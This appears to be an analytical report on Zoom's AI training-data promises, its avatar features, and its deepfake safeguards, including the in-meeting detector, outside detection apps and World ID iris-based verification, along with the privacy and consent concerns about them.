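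Huang has said little in public about customer data. The published outline of his late 2024 podcast interview lists small models, federated AI and the return on AI investments, but not privacy or training data (Black, *Zoom's AI-First Transformation to Boost Business Productivity, Collaboration*). His remark to FutureCIO that companies worry too much about their data is compatible with Zoom's promise, which gives them one less reason to worry. But he is not known to have explained or defended the promise himself.

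### What Zoom trains on instead

In its dataset disclosure, Zoom lists proprietary, synthetic, licensed and publicly available data as training sources for its models. It has collected this data since about 2021, in amounts ranging from about 1 megabyte to 300 terabytes. Zoom reviews each dataset for legal, compliance and security problems before use, and removes personal and copyrighted material "to the extent possible".

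The disclosure rules out very little because it does not name any datasets, and "proprietary" could mean recordings that Zoom paid actors to make, service generated data or something else. The collection also began about two years before the 2023 ban. A reader cannot use the disclosure to check whether Zoom trained on customers' meetings in that time, though none of this is evidence that it did.

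The terms have hardly changed. The version that Zoom filed with a British government purchasing service in January 2026 was still dated 11 August 2023 and contained the same ban. *Zoom Terms of Service* (2026), a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, shows one change in July 2026, when the menu label "API Services" on the page became "AI Services". A copy from September still had the 2023 date.

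Zoom's products have changed much more. On 20 October 2026 the company introduced its Unified Context Layer, which lets employees and AI agents draw on past Zoom conversations, company documents and activity in connected applications, according to EconoTimes' *Zoom Plans AI Rollout Across Workflows Through First Quarter of 2027* (2026). Zoom also plans to open its services to outside AI tools. These changes are compatible with its 2023 promise, because a system can look up an old conversation without training on it. But if the architects adopted the Unified Context Layer, an AI agent preparing for next year's meeting could find the discussion of the client's divorce in the record of this year's meeting.

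## Avatars and deepfake checks in Zoom meetings

Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, wants AI to attend meetings as well as look up past ones. In June 2024 he described "digital twins" that would look and talk like their users and make business decisions for them. Fortune (2024) reported that he hoped to send his own to meetings while he went to the beach. That month, an interviewer asked him what would happen if someone hacked an account and sent out the owner's twin. Yuan answered that Zoom had to make sure "This is Eric; it's not somebody else" and was also working to keep deepfakes from causing problems, according to an extract that 200fifty posted on a forum.

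### From recorded clips to live meetings

In October 2024 Zoom announced its first avatars, or computer-generated likenesses of users, for Clips, its tool for recording short videos to send to colleagues. A user would type a script and an avatar would read it aloud. Zoom planned to release a library of ready-made avatars that December. Custom ones, built from a video of the user, would follow in 2025 with a $12-a-month version of AI Companion, according to ETCentric's *Zoom Updates Its AI Assistant and Previews Custom Avatars* (2024). Smita Hashim, Zoom's chief product officer, said avatars would save people time and let them make more videos.

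Zoom promised "built-in safeguards to help prevent misuse". Journalists criticised this promise as vague. Tavus, which makes similar avatars for advertisers, required a spoken statement of consent, and Microsoft required written permission from the person copied.

Yuan used his own avatar on an earnings call in 2025, the same week custom avatars began to reach customers. PC Gamer reported that he was the second chief executive to do so, after the head of the payments company Klarna. His avatar appeared in a Clips video, so it delivered a script and could not take questions. Yuan had plainly agreed to the copy, but a fraudster could also use a convincing video of a chief executive addressing investors.

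To create one of these avatars, a user records only 30 seconds to two minutes of video, from which Zoom copies both the face and the voice. In TechFinitive's *The story behind Zoom's realistic AI avatar*, a Zoom employee said the company used its own models together with voice cloning from ElevenLabs, a specialist in synthetic speech, and kept sensitive personal data in its private cloud.

On 17 September 2025, Zoom (2025) announced lifelike avatars for live meetings. Roth's *You can soon attend Zoom meetings as your AI avatar* described them as a way to look polished when not "camera-ready". Zoom first planned to release them in December 2025, according to The Technology Express' *Zoom Unveils AI Avatars and Smarter AI Companion 3.0*, but later moved the date to March 2026. They were available by 1 July 2026, when Zoom (2026) published a guide to them, but the exact release date is unclear.

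Zoom builds a 3D avatar from a user's photo, and during the meeting the software copies the user's expressions and head movements onto it. Unlike with the digital twin that Yuan described, the user still has to be at the computer with the camera on. This avoids the hardest problem with digital twins, which is who is responsible for a decision that the software makes alone. However, someone could still use an avatar to impersonate another person.

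### What Zoom's safeguards stop

Zoom makes its main check while the user is creating the avatar. After supplying a photo, the user blinks or moves their head in front of the camera to show that the likeness is their own. This stops the easiest abuse, uploading a finance director's portrait from the company website. Zoom's *AI video security* describes live verification for Clips avatars too. Zoom gives no error rate in either description. Someone with good enough software might fool the check by showing the camera a live deepfake of the director, but they would have little reason to try, because they could use the same deepfake directly in a meeting.

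A user goes through the check only once, and the finished avatar stays in their account. If Zoom does not repeat the check when a meeting starts, a thief who gets into the director's account could animate his avatar with their own face. The interviewer raised a similar danger with Yuan. The meeting avatar changes only the picture, so the thief would also need a copy of the director's voice, which other companies' software could supply.

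Other participants see a small mark on the avatar. Zoom calls it a watermark, but it is visible, unlike Microsoft's hidden audio signal. The mark prevents honest misunderstandings, but it cannot show who is controlling the avatar. People who get used to seeing it might also assume that any face without one is real.

Administrators can turn avatars off for a whole account, a group or a single user, so a bank could turn them off for staff who approve payments. But the setting presumably covers only the bank's own users, so a guest from another company could still appear as an avatar.

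These safeguards don't affect fakes made with other software. Video-call programs accept video from any source the computer presents as a camera, so a fraudster can feed in a swapped face and it will appear in Zoom as ordinary video, with no label. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. According to The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman's World* (2026), deepfake fraud cost businesses more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025.

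### Detecting fakes made elsewhere

In March 2026, Zoom (2026) announced that it would warn users during a meeting when it detected synthetic audio or video. The protection is also meant to work in meetings that other people host, which matters because the host may be the fraudster. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a badge would appear on the suspicious speaker's picture.

Zoom expected to release the feature by April, but in October it gave a new date of December 2026. Sugue (2026), in *Zoom unveils AI governance tools for businesses users*, reports that the feature will analyse audio and video for signs of alteration "outside Zoom" and show a confidence level for each warning. Limiting it to outside alterations makes sense because Zoom's own products now generate faces and, through a live voice translator, speech. A detector that flagged everything synthetic would flag customers who use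 those products. But people also use other companies' tools honestly. Someone who has lost their speech and talks through another company's synthetic voice, for example, could set off a warning.

There are no known published error rates for Zoom's detector. The nearest figures are for a detection app from the security company Pindrop that works in Zoom meetings. Pindrop says the app continuously checks a meeting's audio and video for traces of AI generation and alerts the host. By Pindrop's own figures in Biometric Update, it detects synthetic audio with up to 99% accuracy and wrongly flags less than 1% of real audio.

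Deepfakes are so rare that even a detector with those rates could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's meetings have 10,000 participants in a day, one of them is fake, and the software judges each person once. With a 1% false alarm rate, it would probably catch the fake but would also flag about 100 real people. Staff who see that many mistaken warnings may learn to ignore them. Pindrop's false alarm rate may be well below 1%, and a company could greatly reduce the number of false alarms by checking only sensitive calls. But Pindrop's figures can't be used to judge Zoom's detector, since detectors vary widely. In tests by the broadcaster NPR, Pindrop's detector beat its competitors by 40 percentage points.

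False alarms may be most harmful in recruitment, where an applicant can lose the job because of an interviewer's doubt. BrightHire, an interviewing company that Zoom owns, has added deepfake detection to live interviews and can run it automatically on every one. To address concerns about mistakes, Zoom attaches evidence to each warning for the employer to review. This is better than a score alone, but it helps a wrongly flagged applicant only if the employer reviews the evidence fairly and gives the applicant a chance to explain.

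Other companies can also build detectors for Zoom. According to Zoom, outside apps have been able since April 2026 to receive one chosen participant's video, run it through a detection model and return the result during the meeting. The app can attach its result to a particular person because each participant has a separate stream. Checking someone's identity this way can involve sending their face and voice to another company's servers.

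Zoom announced the new date for its detector alongside several tools for controlling its customers' AI. One will show administrators which AI agents are running in their organisation, also from December. Another, due in January 2027, will let administrators require human review before staff send certain AI-written material to clients, and exclude chosen channels from AI processing. A third, due the same month, will archive AI-generated notes and summaries for businesses that must keep records. Zoom has already released a fourth, which carries confidentiality labels from Microsoft's systems into meetings. Russell Dicker, the current chief product officer, said organisations needed the same visibility and control over AI as over any other critical system. These tools would not have helped Arup, because they deal mostly with what a customer's own AI reads and writes.

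### World ID: checking for a verified human

Zoom also offers a check that uses a person's World ID instead of looking for signs of fakery. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity project World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A user first gets a World ID by visiting an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs their face and irises to establish that they are a unique human.

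When a user joins a Zoom meeting, World's phone app compares three pictures: the Orb's photo of their face, a new selfie and a frame from the Zoom video. If all three match, a badge on the user's video shows everyone that they are a verified human. Hosts can require the check before letting people in, and participants can ask for it during the call. Zoom (2026) states that the comparison happens on the user's device and that neither Zoom nor other participants receive personal data. There are no known published error rates for the match.

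World ID for Zoom became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October 2026, Torpey reported in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). Few people can use it so far. World had about 18 million verified users and 1,500 active Orbs in April, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) noted that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

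The case for World ID is that detectors have to keep up with improving fakes. Zoom and World both said that frame-by-frame detection was increasingly unreliable, according to The Next Web. This argument was awkward for Zoom, which had announced its own detector a month earlier, though its official position is that customers need both methods. Brendan Ittelson, Zoom's chief ecosystem officer, presented World ID as one more choice for customers, and had earlier welcomed Pindrop's app as added protection for sensitive conversations. Huang has made no known public comment on avatars, deepfakes or deepfake detection at Zoom.

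The check would make an attack like the one on Arup much harder, because a deepfake of the finance director's face would not match the criminal's own Orb photo. But the badge confirms only that the face on screen belongs to the person the Orb scanned. That person might not be the finance director, and a job applicant could still send a better-qualified friend to the interview.

One check also keeps the badge active on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. During that time, someone other than the person who passed the check might be using the account. A new check during the call would address this, but someone has to be suspicious enough to ask for one. It is unclear how the system would treat one of Zoom's own realistic avatars, which is synthetic but designed to resemble its user.

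### Iris scans and pressure from employers

Authorities in several places have acted against World. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later Kenya's High Court told it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, because World had induced people to consent by giving them its cryptocurrency. The Philippines' privacy commission reached a similar conclusion about consent in October 2025.

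World says it does not need to hold the images because they stay encrypted on the user's phone. Tiago Sada, its chief product officer, has cited the project's published code as evidence. This is a good answer to fears of a central store of iris images if the system works as described, but it does not address the Kenyan and Philippine objection about how freely people had agreed to the scan.

That objection is more serious when an employer is involved. In its sales material for the Zoom product, World offers to place an Orb in the customer's office so that any employee can enrol. Someone who refused a scan in exchange for free cryptocurrency lost only the cryptocurrency, but an employee who refuses one may lose access to meetings their job depends on. A host who requires verification could also shut out a client or job applicant who has never been scanned by an Orb.

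Zoom's spokesperson, Travis Isaman, told The Next Web that the company was giving customers "more ways to build trust into their workflows", depending on their needs. Zoom does not require World ID and offers other tools, so a company that dislikes iris scans can avoid them. But, as with AI Companion, that company's employees may not get to choose. Devlin (2026), in *Zoom, Tools for Humanity Partner to Tackle AI Impersonation and Deep Fakes*, called the integration an intriguing step if users were willing to enrol.

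The early adopters are not very strong evidence of demand, because World named Bain Capital and Pantera Capital among its first partners for the Zoom product, and Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had already bought World's cryptocurrency. Torpey also says that one of Altman's companies makes fake video easier to produce while another sells a way to prove that a person is real. Zoom's position is similar but milder. It sells avatars and is adding checks for fakes, but it labels its avatars and checks who makes them.

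### Checks before a copy exists and during a call

Microsoft's approval and verification steps for custom voices and Zoom's camera check both take place before anyone can use the copied voice or face. They protect the person being copied and can prevent harm rather than only warn about it. They are also more useful than detection for recorded clips, because someone can download a clip and post it where Zoom's detector doesn't run. Microsoft is stricter because it reviews the intended use of the voice, while Zoom mainly checks that the face belongs to the user. Zoom's approach suits a feature for millions of office workers, but it would not stop someone from using their own avatar to mislead people.

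Checks during a call protect the people watching and can catch a fake from any source, so they are the only kind in Zoom's product that could have helped the Arup employee. They are harder to do well, because they must produce a result while the conversation continues and their developers do not control the software that made the fake. Their mistakes also do more harm than those of the camera check, where a user who fails by accident can blink again. An applicant whom a detector wrongly flags may never learn why the interview went badly.

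For large payments, a company can avoid relying on either kind of check by having the employee hang up and call the finance director on a number already on file. The employee then does not have to judge whether the face on the screen was real.
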